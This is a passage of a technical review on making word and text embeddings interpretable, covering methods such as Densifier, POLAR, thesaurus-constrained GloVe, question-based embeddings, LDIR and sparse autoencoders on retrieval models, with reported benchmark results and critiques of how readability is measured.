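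With 400-dimensional Twitter vectors, a single Densifier dimension ranked words and phrases by sentiment better than any system in a 2015 competition, with a rank correlation of 0.654 against 0.626 for the winner. In a separate test on news vectors, 300 labelled words were enough for good results. Rothe and colleagues also used the rotated vectors in a neural network that classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 66.6% with all 400 dimensions, 66.2% with 40 and 64.6% with four. The network also received scores from sentiment word lists, which may have offset some of the accuracy lost by using fewer dimensions.

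Word frequency was harder to isolate. It gave a correlation of only 0.361 on English news vectors, probably because rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones.

Densifier finds its rotation by repeated adjustment, which can fail on some training lists. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, squared the distances in the formula, which gives the problem an exact solution, the leading eigenvector of a matrix. Across eight tests on sentiment and concreteness, their method scored 0.581 and Densifier scored 0.580. A standard linear classifier, whose weights also define a direction, scored higher, at 0.618.

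Once a property has its own dimension, a user can delete that dimension. Dufter and Schütze did this with gender. Before the deletion, *actress* had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with *woman* and 0.23 with *man*, the widest gap toward *woman* among the occupations they examined. Afterwards the widest was 0.11, for *lawyer*. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure whether programs using the vectors became less biased.

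Rothe and colleagues isolated three properties, but the other dimensions remain as unreadable as before. They hoped to split an embedding into a dozen or so meaningful parts, which would still describe a vocabulary very coarsely.

### Merging axes to follow changes in meaning

Several hundred ICA axes in arbitrary order are hard to survey. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, ordered them by theme. They represented each axis by the average of its top 100 word vectors, then looked for the circular ordering that kept neighbouring axes as similar as possible. On GloVe, one series of consecutive axes covers Serbia and Russia, then Germany, France, Canada and Australia, then the English counties, and finally football. Merging neighbouring axes then gives a vector with fewer dimensions.

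SCDTour, by Aida and Bollegala, adapts this to the study of how words change meaning. When it orders the axes, it considers both how similar they are in theme and how much each one helps to detect change. Before testing it on that task, Aida and Bollegala merged GloVe's axes by theme alone and got these scores:

| GloVe vectors | Sorting words into categories | Similarity | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
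| All 300 dimensions | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 100 merged axes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 20 merged axes | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 5 merged axes | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

With 100 axes, each combining three of the originals, the losses are modest. With 20 axes, each combining 15, analogies fail almost completely. Performance on similarity declines less and remains well above the 0.23 that the 20 strongest principal components achieve.

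To study changes in meaning, the SCDTour paper used 200-dimensional SGNS vectors trained on American texts from two periods, 1810 to the 1860s and the 1960s to the 2010s. The meaning of *graft* shifted from gardening to medicine between them. With 20 merged axes, the strongest axis for the older *graft* had *pear*, *vine* and *tree* among its top words, and the strongest for the newer one had *respiratory*, *chronic* and *infection*. Ordering the axes by theme alone lost the gardening sense when they were merged to 20. With five axes, no method gave coherent lists. SCDTour's lists for *graft* were *laboratory, deduce, imaginary, varmint, jury* and *illness, dental, m, nightgown, hem*.

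Even 20 axes don't always work. For example, *tree* kept its meaning, but the top words on its strongest axis changed from *pear*, *vine* and *tree* to *broome*, *hampshire* and *mistake*. The benchmark has only 37 target words, so small differences between methods mean little. Readable axes also may not be the best for detecting change. Aida and Bollegala (2025) found in *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions* that, for vectors from language models, the top 10% of principal components represented changes in meaning better than the top 10% of ICA axes.

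### Too few axes for every concept

A rotation can't add dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has royal words along (1, 0), fruit words along (0, 1) and music words along (0.71, 0.71). Two perpendicular axes can't align with all three directions. If they align with royalty and fruit, *violin* will appear to be partly about royalty and partly about fruit. A sparse dictionary could solve this by adding a third feature, but each vector would then have three coordinates instead of two.

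An embedding with 300 dimensions has the same problem on a larger scale. It can have at most 300 axes at right angles, which gives 600 themes if both ends of every axis are readable. By comparison, SINr sorted the vocabulary of the British National Corpus into 8,454 groups. ICA also uses some axes for whatever is distinctive in the corpus. In the news text that Musil and Mareček used, years, percentages and basketball scores each had their own axis, leaving fewer for everything else.

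People do seem to recognise more of the dimensions when vectors are longer. Templeton's (2020) *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (also known as *Word Equations*) recoded 300-dimensional fastText vectors into about 3,000 sparse dimensions. Without seeing any labels, judges found 31% of the intruders in the original vectors and 80% in the sparse ones. The same correction for guessing implies that they recognised the intruder on about three quarters of the sparse dimensions, compared with a little over half for Musil and Mareček's ICA axes. The tests differed in their words and intruders, so the comparison is rough.

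## Can the axes be named in advance?

Rotations and sparse methods mostly leave the reader to name the dimensions afterwards. In other methods, researchers name all the dimensions first and then fit the vectors to them. They have taken these names from a thesaurus, pairs of opposites, ordinary words, and features that people rate.

### Training GloVe with a thesaurus

The most direct approach is to change the training objective, as Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) did in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, which sorts English words into a tree of concepts, and assigned one group to each dimension of a GloVe model. The groups have names such as GOVERNMENT, WARFARE and FOOD. They then added a penalty to GloVe's objective:

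J = Σ f(X) × [ (w · c + b_w + b_c − log X)² + k × (Σ g(w_l) + Σ g(c_l)) ]

The first inner sum covers every dimension l whose group contains the word, and w_l is the word's value on that dimension. The second does the same for the context. The setting k, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, controls the strength of the penalty. The function g falls as the value rises:

g(x) = ½e^(−2x) if x is below 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

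A word in the WARFARE group adds 3.7 to the inner sum if its value on the group's dimension is −1, 0.5 if the value is 0, and 0.09 if it is 1. Training therefore pushes the word up along that dimension, but less strongly as its value rises.

Like the ℓ1 penalty, this one depends on the axes. Suppose that in the small corpus dimension 1 belongs to a royalty group (*king*, *queen*) and dimension 2 to a fruit group (*apple*). Before the 45-degree rotation, each word has the value 1 on its group's dimension and g is 0.09. Afterward, each has 0.71 there and g is 0.13, so the objective is now lower for the unrotated version.

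In an intrusion test with five judges and one question per dimension, the judges found 28% of the intruders for ordinary GloVe and 71% for the thesaurus version. After the correction for guessing, they recognised the intruder on about 10% and 63% of the dimensions. Performance hardly changed. Analogy accuracy went from 71.0% to 71.2%, and the average correlation over 13 similarity tests rose from 0.552 to 0.579. Word2vec trained on the same text scored higher on the similarity tests, at 0.614. The effect on sentiment classification is less clear, because the thesaurus version scored 78.3% but the paper gives two scores for ordinary GloVe, 72.6% and 77.3%.

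Şenel and colleagues made SPINE vectors and sparse overcomplete vectors from the same GloVe model, and these did much worse on analogies, at 12.6% and 54.5% respectively.

With more dimensions, the vectors performed slightly better but became harder to read. The readability figures below come from a lenient version of the category score, which gives credit when as few as five words of a category rank near the top:

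| Dimensions | Category score, GloVe | Category score, with thesaurus | Similarity, GloVe | Similarity, with thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| 300 | 29.2 | 65.2 | 0.552 | 0.579 |
| 400 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 0.554 | 0.586 |

Şenel and colleagues explain that keeping every dimension coherent is harder when there are more of them. The extra groups were also smaller. The 200-dimensional version used only groups of at least 76 words, while the 400-dimensional version included groups as small as 36.

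Changing the training was important for performance. For comparison, the researchers averaged the finished GloVe vectors of the words in each thesaurus group and used each word's dot products with the 300 averages as its new vector. The category score was almost the same, at 65.0, and sentiment accuracy was 77.3%, but the similarity correlation fell to 0.252. The averages probably overlap a lot, so a word that scores high on one group tends to score high on many others, which makes unrelated words look alike.

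### Scales between opposites

Naming the axes of a finished embedding can do less damage. Psychologists have long asked people to place a word such as *love* on scales between opposites, a technique known as the semantic differential. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to word2vec and GloVe.

Each axis in POLAR is the difference between the vectors of two antonyms, such as *hot* minus *cold*. If d₁, d₂ and so on are these differences, the new vector e for a word with the old vector x has to satisfy:

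x = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + e_N d_N

If the differences are the rows of a matrix D, this becomes x = Dᵀe. The solution is e = (Dᵀ)⁺x, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.

This differs from taking dot products. Suppose that *hot* minus *cold* is (2, 0), *hard* minus *soft* is (1, 1), and *granite* has the vector (1, 1). The dot product of *granite* with the hot–cold direction is 2, which would make granite seem hot. But the vector for *granite* equals *hard* minus *soft*, so POLAR gives it 0 on hot–cold and 1 on hard–soft.

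Mathew and colleagues merged two existing collections of antonym pairs and removed duplicates, which left 1,468 pairs. With more pairs than the embedding has dimensions, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest one. A word's value on one scale therefore depends on which other scales are in the set. If *boiling* minus *freezing* were the same vector as *hot* minus *cold*, each scale would get half the value that hot–cold would get without boiling–freezing in the set. With close to 300 pairs for a 300-dimensional embedding, the solution becomes so unstable that the researchers left those sizes out of their results.

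They also tried smaller sets of pairs, chosen at random, by how widely the vocabulary varied along each pair, or by how little each pair overlapped with those already chosen. About 400 pairs were enough for most tasks, and the selection method mattered only for small sets. The printed formula for avoiding overlap selects the pair with the lowest average dot product, when it should select the one whose average is closest to zero. It could therefore choose cold–hot straight after hot–cold, which is the same scale reversed.

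These are some of the results with all the pairs:

| Test | word2vec | POLAR, from word2vec | GloVe | POLAR, from GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| Analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Sentiment | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The sentiment scores are consistent with the algebra. As long as the differences span all 300 dimensions, anyone can recover x exactly from e, so a linear classifier can do with POLAR vectors whatever it could do with the originals. The cosines do change, because the pseudo-inverse shrinks directions along which many antonyms differ and stretches the others. This rescaling, rather than the names, may have helped GloVe on the similarity tests. Running POLAR on random pairs of words would show how much the opposites contribute.

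Mathew and colleagues tested whether the scales made sense to people by showing three judges ten scales for each of 100 words. Five were POLAR's top five, the scales on which the word had its most extreme values, and the other five came at random from the bottom half. The judges chose the five that best described the word. Their most popular choice was in POLAR's top five for 88% of the words (50% by chance). Their two most popular choices were both in the top five for 67% of words (22% by chance), and their five most popular choices matched the top five exactly for 9% (under 1% by chance).

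The judges agreed on an average of 2.4 scales per word. If that counts the scales that all three chose, random choice would give 1.25, so people differ about which scales matter beyond the first two or three. The test also measured only whether a scale was relevant, not whether the word was at the correct end of it.

### Writing one word as a sum of others

The vectors in *Word Equations* have ordinary words as their dimensions. Templeton used sparse coding, but instead of letting the program learn the dictionary, he filled it with about 3,000 existing fastText word vectors. Each dimension then has a name from the start. One randomly selected result begins:

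carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

The full equation has nine words and 11 terms for grammar. In early experiments, each dictionary word carried some grammatical information along with its meaning, which made the equations confusing. Templeton therefore built separate directions for features such as nouns, plurals and capital letters, and removed these directions from the dictionary words.

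An explicit vector also has words as labels, but its numbers record co-occurrence. In the word equation, 0.79 means that the vectors for *carbon* and *nitrogen* are largely similar, which could be true even if the two words never occurred together. The weight also depends on which other words are in the dictionary. If *nitrogen* were missing, other words would take its place. A reader could trace a PPMI value to particular sentences in the corpus, but can't do that with the 0.79. But nine words are much easier to take in than the hundreds of entries in a typical explicit row.

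Judges found 80% of the intruders on these dimensions, and 84% when they were given the name as a hint. They found 77% on the sparse overcomplete vectors in the same test, so the names help, but most of the coherence comes from sparse coding.

The cost depends on the task and on how short the equations are:

| Vectors | Active dimensions per word | Analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
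| fastText | 300 | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Word equations, longer | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Word equations, shorter | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |

Classifiers did as well as before or better, and a person can read their weights. The strongest weights for film reviews were −157 for *dreadful*, −153 for *horrible* and +150 for *fabulous*. Analogy scores fell sharply. Sparse coding can give similar words very different equations, and then their cosine is low. When Templeton rebuilt dense vectors by adding up the longer equations, the rebuilt vectors scored 83% on analogies, so most of the information was still there. Vectors rebuilt from the shorter equations scored only 33%, so the versions that are easiest to read have also lost a lot of information.

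### Predicting how people rate words

Axis names can also come from psychology. Binder and colleagues (2016) chose 65 features of experience that neuroscientists link to particular brain systems, such as colour, pain, speech and fear. They asked people to rate 535 words on each feature from 0 to 6. *Dog* scored 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while *love* scored 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for cognition.

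If a program can learn to predict these ratings from word embeddings, it can turn any word's vector into 65 named numbers. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) used this method to compare count-based and predictive vectors in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*. They trained all their static vectors on the same 3.9 billion words, with 300 dimensions each. The count-based ones were PPMI vectors compressed with SVD, so their dimensions, like those of the predictive vectors, had no labels.

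The program was a linear regression that first reduces each vector to 30 combinations of its dimensions. The researchers trained it on all the words but one, predicted the ratings of the missing word, and repeated this for every word. They then correlated the predicted and human ratings for each feature. They also checked how often a word's true ratings were among the ten sets closest to the prediction:

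| Vectors | Average correlation per feature | Correct word in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| PPMI with SVD, two-word window | 0.70 | 57% |
| GloVe, two-word window | 0.69 | 58% |
| SGNS, two-word window | 0.74 | 64% |
| PPMI with SVD, grammatically related words | 0.72 | 61% |
| SGNS, grammatically related words | 0.76 | 71% |

SGNS was consistently ahead, but not by much. GloVe, which Chersoni and colleagues class as a count model, was level with compressed PPMI.

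Broadly the same features were easy or hard to predict for all the vectors. Cognition, causation, social features and taste were the easiest, and most other bodily sensations, space and time were harder. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that text contains less information about things people learn through their senses. However, colour, shape, motion, loudness and music were all easy to predict, while brightness and darkness were hard to tell apart. Negative emotions were easier to predict than positive ones. Both PPMI and SGNS generally did better on spatial features, on time and on whether something is human when the contexts were grammatically related words instead of all nearby words.

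A second experiment seems to show a much larger gap. With a two-word window, a classifier using the original 300-dimensional vectors distinguished concrete nouns from abstract ones with 100% accuracy for SGNS and 69% for compressed PPMI. For distinguishing positive words from negative ones, accuracy was 83% for SGNS and 52% for PPMI, which is no better than always choosing the more common answer. It is hard to see how PPMI vectors could predict ratings for happiness and harm fairly well but contain no information about whether a word is positive.

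The reason may be that the numbers are so small. Chersoni and colleagues used SVD's columns without multiplying them by their singular values, so each column has length one across 345,000 words, and a typical entry is about 0.002. A classifier that penalises large weights, as many do by default, would not use such small numbers well.

The named features can also help explain what a classifier has learned. A classifier given the 65 predicted ratings relied mainly on face, body, human, speech and lifelike motion to pick out animate nouns. For verbs of cooking, it relied on taste, temperature and smell.

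### Words outside the list

A thesaurus or a set of ratings covers only a small part of the vocabulary, so most words get their values indirectly. In the thesaurus version of GloVe, only 16,242 of the 287,847 words belonged to any group, and the penalty acted directly on fewer than 0.05% of the numbers in the word vectors. The other words moved because GloVe keeps words with similar contexts close together. This usually worked well. For example, *army*, *soldiers* and *troops* were not in the WARFARE group but ended up with high values on its dimension.

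The same process can spread a mistake. The TASTE group contained *polish*, in the sense of refinement. The corpus did not distinguish *polish* from *Polish*, so the top of the TASTE dimension also included *warsaw*, *kraków* and *katarzyna*. A reader who trusted the name would wrongly associate Warsaw with taste. Şenel and colleagues found this example while looking for bad ones, and they report that most of the dimensions they inspected were sensible.

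Word equations have a similar problem with words that the dictionary can't describe well. Templeton's five most frequently used dictionary words included *imposes*, which helped to represent *carries*, *puts* and *introduces*, and *cruft*, which covered technical terms, fantasy terms and acronyms. He attributes most of these cases to the rules for choosing the dictionary, which had removed better candidates. The equation for the surname *Coulson* starts with 0.85 *hacking*, which gives the reader little information about the surname. The term presumably comes from news coverage of Andy Coulson, a British newspaper editor who went to prison over phone hacking.

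The Binder ratings are just as limited. They cover 535 words, which *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) calls a severe restriction. The paper mentions earlier work that used word embeddings to extend the ratings to many more words, but there are no human ratings for those new words to compare with the predictions.

### How seed words sway an axis

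Each POLAR scale depends on two words, so an unexpected sense of either word can change what the scale measures. For *unlock*, the judges preferred the scales fee–freebie and power–weakness, but POLAR's top five included mobile–stationary and curve–square. Mathew and colleagues attribute this difference to the text used to train the embedding. People often write about unlocking mobile phones, so the mobile–stationary scale may partly measure whether a word has to do with phones.

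A common remedy is to average several pairs. For a danger axis, for example, researchers subtract the vectors of *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* from those of *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening*, and average the differences. A word's score is the length of its projection onto this axis. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) compared axes like this with human ratings of animals, clothes, cities and other things, measuring how often an axis put two words in the same order as people did. Chance alone would produce the same order half the time.

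With GloVe vectors, the average was 64%, but it varied greatly from one axis to another:

| Words and property | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| First names by gender | 87% |
| Professions by gender | 85% |
| Animals by danger | 70% |
| Clothes by wealth | 62% |
| Animals by intelligence | 48% |
| Sports by speed | 46% |

A reader can't tell from the names that the gender axis works and the intelligence axis doesn't. In one test of 13 animals, the size axis ranked *ant* third largest, behind *whale* and *mammoth*. It also greatly overestimated the size of *mammoth*, perhaps because the word is also an adjective meaning "huge".

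When Erk and Apidianaki fitted an axis to human ratings alone, without any seed words, it put only 54% of pairs in the right order. Most of the categories have about 50 words, while a GloVe vector has 300 dimensions, so some direction nearly always fits the ratings perfectly. They found a perfect fit every time even after shuffling the ratings among the words.

Combining the seed words with the ratings raised the average to 80%. When the axes are ranked by how well they did with seed words alone, the bottom fifth improved by 27 points and the top fifth by less than two.

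### Does a good prediction prove the name?

The test on held-out words is meant to rule out meaningless fits like the ones to shuffled ratings. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prediction is not Explanation* that this test isn't enough. They predicted the Binder ratings from the input vectors of the language model BERT and got a correlation of 0.74. When they replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature, so that *dog* had the value 3 for *vision*, the correlation was still 0.71.

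This result is weaker evidence against Chersoni and colleagues' work than it first appears. Herasimchyk and colleagues' correlation compares how the features rank within each word. Under their scheme, all three-letter words have exactly the same ranking and other short words have similar ones, so a program could do fairly well by giving every word the same answer. Chersoni and colleagues also calculated correlations for one feature at a time, which compare words with one another, so giving every word the same answer would get no credit. Random vectors scored 0.20 on the within-word correlation and −0.01 on the single-feature correlation.

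Herasimchyk and colleagues found a clearer difference when they checked whether each word's predicted features gave it the right neighbours. On average, 56% of the ten nearest neighbours were correct with the real ratings and 30% with the word lengths. They conclude that these predictions recover which words are similar, but not the particular properties that make them similar. For example, a program could give a new fruit a high rating for taste because its vector resembles those of other foods, even if the embedding contains nothing specific to taste. The rating would still be right for most words, but it would be least reliable for words that differ from their neighbours on that property, such as a flavourless fruit.

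## Does the trade-off hold for text embeddings made by language models?

Word2vec and GloVe give *mouse* the same vector wherever it appears. A language model such as BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and starts with one vector for each. A series of layers then adjusts each token's vector according to the other tokens in the text. By the last layer, *mouse* has a different vector in a sentence about cheese than in one about keyboards. To represent a whole text, a program usually averages the tokens' vectors or takes the vector of one special token. The resulting text embedding typically has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, none of them labeled. Programs compare text embeddings by dot product or cosine. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves both measures unchanged, so, as with word2vec, the comparison gives no reason to expect individual axes to match meanings.

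Some individual dimensions respond to properties that people can name. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of nine properties, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. In BERT's averaged vectors, dimension 544 tended to be higher for the negated sentences. A classifier that used only the most relevant dimensions picked out the negated sentence 93% of the time. But dimension 544 may also respond to many other things, so a high value there isn't enough to conclude that the text contains a negation.

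### Answers to questions as dimensions

One solution is to choose the dimensions' labels first, as POLAR did with pairs of opposites. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues made each dimension the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text mentions time. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and smaller language models answered them for each text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

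They used these vectors to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories in a scanner. They compared them with an established set of explicit count-based vectors, whose 985 dimensions each record how often words occur with one particular word. Both methods therefore had labelled dimensions. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.114 for the questions and 0.097 for the counts. Both are low partly because brain scans are noisy. For one listener, 29 questions did slightly better than all 985 counts, at 0.122 against 0.118. The questions also did slightly better than BERT's unlabelled vectors, but 7% worse than the best vectors from the larger LLaMA models.

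Questions did much worse at search. On a set of 5,210 documents, using 2,000 questions gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.45. This measure is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Plain word counts scored 0.37. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight, scored 0.77, and adding the questions to BM25 raised its score only to 0.80.

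Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, argue that questions written this way are often too general, so too many texts get a yes. Their method, CQG-MBQA, first groups similar texts using an ordinary dense embedding. It then shows a language model some texts from one group alongside texts from neighbouring groups, and asks for questions whose answer is yes only for the first group. To separate whales and dolphins from sharks and giraffes, for example, "Does it live in water?" and "Is it a mammal?" are both too broad, but a question about echolocation works. The program scores each question as:

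quality = (share of yes answers inside the group) − (share of yes answers outside it)

The method keeps the best questions and drops near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614. Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions for each of 8.8 million passages would cost about $245,000, so Sun and colleagues trained a small network to predict the answers from a dense embedding of the text, which cuts the cost to about $41. The network matches GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time, but most answers are meant to be "no", so a network that always predicted "no" might also score highly.

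The answer to a clear question can also be doubtful. In one illustration from Benara and colleagues, the answer to "Is the article about AI?" is yes for the sentence "Apple is a technology company". They also found that language models did little better than chance at judging whether a text was about mathematics research, because the models answered yes for texts from other fields that had a lot of numbers and notation. A reader who trusted the label would be misled, as with ESA's sports articles for "Estonia economy".

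To measure readability, Sun and colleagues count the questions whose answer is yes for both texts in a pair, which is the dot product of the two vectors. They call this count cognitive load, since a person would have to read that many questions to see why the texts are similar. On seven sets of sentence pairs, the average was 1,467 for questions written by the earlier method and 449 for CQG-MBQA. Both are far above the ten or so features that Guillot and colleagues set as a target for a readable word. Some of the questions are also uninformative. For example, the answer to "Is the article intended for educational purposes?" is yes for the titles of two medical papers, one about cocoa and one about chocolate.

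Using fewer questions, or requiring more confidence before counting an answer as yes, lowers both the load and the accuracy. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) arranges the questions in levels and reports a better balance between load and accuracy. When only a few questions are available, those from the shallower levels can work better. The researchers checked only a sample of the questions by hand and say that judging the questions' quality will require a fuller test with people.

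### Concepts and texts as reference points

Another way to label a text embedding is to compare it with the embeddings of things that already have names. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, do this with the names of Wikipedia categories. Markovitch was one of the two inventors of ESA, and the method is a natural successor to it, with one important difference. ESA calculates a word's value on a concept from the text of a Wikipedia article. Here the language model embeds both the text and the category's name, and the value is the cosine between them:

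value(text, concept) = cos(f(text), f(name of the concept))

f stands for whichever model the user wants to understand. For "This is now a very contagious virus", the top concepts were *viruses*, *disease outbreaks* and *virus taxonomy*.

Wikipedia's categories form a hierarchy, with 37 at the first level and 3,467 at the third. To keep the list manageable, the program starts with the 37 and repeatedly adds subcategories of whichever concept is strongest in the texts being studied. Most experiments used 768 concepts, the same number as the model's dimensions.

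The concepts can reveal errors in how a model represents a text's meaning. For "Manhattan Project", one model's top concepts were about nuclear technology, while another's were *city-states*, *New York City nightlife* and *theatre by city*. In the second model's original vectors, "Manhattan Project" was closer to "New York" than to "Nuclear bomb", which confirmed the mistake.

Converting the vectors to concepts lowered the accuracy of a classifier that labels each text by its nearest neighbours. Across seven topic-classification tasks, the average loss was 3.7 percentage points, ranging from almost nothing to 8. Simhi and Markovitch left out tasks such as sentiment classification because the categories don't include the concepts relevant to them.

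They also ran an unusually strict test with people. Three graduate students saw only a document's top three concepts and chose between two possible topics. A classifier using the original vectors had misclassified half or nearly half of the documents, so someone who always chose the true topic would agree with it only about half the time. The students' majority choice agreed with it on 65% to 85% of the documents, depending on the dataset, so the concepts seem to convey some of the model's errors as well as its successes. But the test used at most 20 documents from each dataset.

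*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses whole texts as the reference points instead of category names. It selects 200 or 500 "anchor texts" from 6.8 million sentences, choosing texts far from those already selected. Each dimension is the cosine between the embedded text and one anchor. For example, one anchor is the title of a paper on antenna design. Another antenna paper scores 0.66 on it, and a paper on recognising names in text scores 0.36. Rotating the underlying embedding would not change these values.

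Wang and colleagues compared LDIR with other labelled vectors and with dense ones. Similarity here is the correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs, retrieval measures how near the top relevant documents appear, and clustering measures how well automatic groups match the true ones. All scores are averages over six or seven datasets, with 100 as perfect:

| Vectors | Dimensions | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
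|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Labelled* | | | | |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 23.9 | 10.6 |
| BM25 | not fixed | not tested | 43.2 | not tested |
| Questions, earlier method | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| LDIR, from AnglE | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| LDIR, from AnglE | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| *Unlabelled* | | | | |
| GloVe, averaged | 300 | 62.7 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
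| BERT, averaged | 768 | 54.8 | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |

LDIR is best compared with AnglE, the dense model used to compute its cosines. With 500 anchors, LDIR scored about three points lower than AnglE on similarity and clustering, but nearly ten points lower on retrieval.

The evidence that people can read LDIR's vectors is weak, because Wang and colleagues had no people judge them and measured readability only by cognitive load. That measure requires zeros and ones, so they set each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. This gave a load of 14, but with only 25 ones per text the load could never have exceeded 25. The conversion also lowered the similarity score from 82.8 to 75.9, slightly below CQG-MBQA's 77.6, so the most accurate version of LDIR is not the one with the low load.

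Counting dimensions also ignores how easily a reader can interpret each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a similarity of 0.66 to a paper title is harder to interpret than a "yes" answer. They tried to make the values more specific by using separate models for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. This version averaged 61.4 on three sets of sentence pairs, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA.

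Anderka and Stein showed that ESA worked about as well when its documents didn't correspond to clear concepts. Similarly, LDIR worked about as well with 800 randomly chosen anchor texts as with 800 carefully spaced ones. With enough anchors, a designer could probably choose ones that are easy to read without losing much accuracy.

### Sparse features from a search model

Sparse recoding, which made word vectors easier to read, also works on text embeddings. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to SimLM, a dense retrieval model that finds passages whose embeddings are close to a query's embedding. The autoencoder rewrites each 768-dimensional embedding as a sum of a few features, k on average, from a dictionary of 24,576. The researchers trained it on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries.

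Park and colleagues adapted the intrusion test by replacing words with passages. They gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was right 46% of the time for SimLM's original dimensions and 86% for the features with k = 32. After the usual correction for guessing, these become 40% and 84%. The comparison is a little unclear, because dense vectors have almost no zeros and Park and colleagues don't explain which passages counted as inactive for the original dimensions.

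The table sets the intrusion scores beside two measures of search quality. For the first, the researchers rebuilt dense vectors from the features and searched with those. For the second, they skipped the rebuilding and put the features into a formula like BM25's, with each feature taking the place of a word. Both columns give the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten results:

| Vectors | Intruders found | Search with rebuilt vectors | Search with features |
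|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM, original | 0.46 | 0.411 (original vectors) | does not apply |
| k = 32 | 0.86 | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| k = 48 | 0.83 | 0.338 | 0.353 |
| k = 64 | 0.81 | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| k = 128 | 0.76 | 0.371 | 0.368 |

The trade-off is clear here, since search improves but the features get harder to recognise as more of them become active. The most readable version still scored almost twice as high as BM25's 0.183 on the same queries. This labelled version also has a smaller index, at 0.57 gigabytes compared with 26 for SimLM's dense vectors, whereas labelled word vectors had much larger files than unlabelled ones.

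The features help most when a query and a passage use different words. For 988 of the 6,980 test queries, BM25 did not rank the right passage in its top 1,000. One of these queries used *womb* where the passage used *uterus*. On these 988 queries, search with the features scored up to 0.143, and SimLM itself scored 0.185.

A language model also wrote a short description of each feature, and six graduate students were tested on using these descriptions. Given the descriptions of one passage's features, they picked it out from nine random passages 94% of the time. This task is fairly easy, since recognising the general topic would often be enough. In a harder task, they saw a query, two passages and the relevant descriptions, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right at least 90% of the time. But the results include no comparison group who saw the passages without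 the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much the descriptions helped.

The descriptions can also show why a search failed. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and missed the right one, which was about viruses needing a host. The query and the wrong passage shared a feature described as "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". The right passage had a feature for viruses and host cells, but the query didn't activate it.

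Very common features rank high but reveal little about a passage's subject, like *the* in a table of raw counts. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, one of the strongest features was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text". Giving less weight to features that are active in many passages, as tf-idf does for words, moved "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" to the top.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Latent Terms* reports that dense retrieval models contain a vocabulary of features that is easy to extract and can be used directly with BM25. As with ordinary words, a few of these features are very common and most are rare. *Xetrieval* trains one autoencoder on both queries and documents, so that the same set of features, with their descriptions, can explain why a document matched a query.

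### Testing features without descriptions

Researchers often score a feature by having a language model describe it, then checking whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by returning to intruder detection. They tested features inside SmolLM2, a small language model, rather than features of a finished text embedding. Each item had four short passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, with the relevant tokens highlighted.

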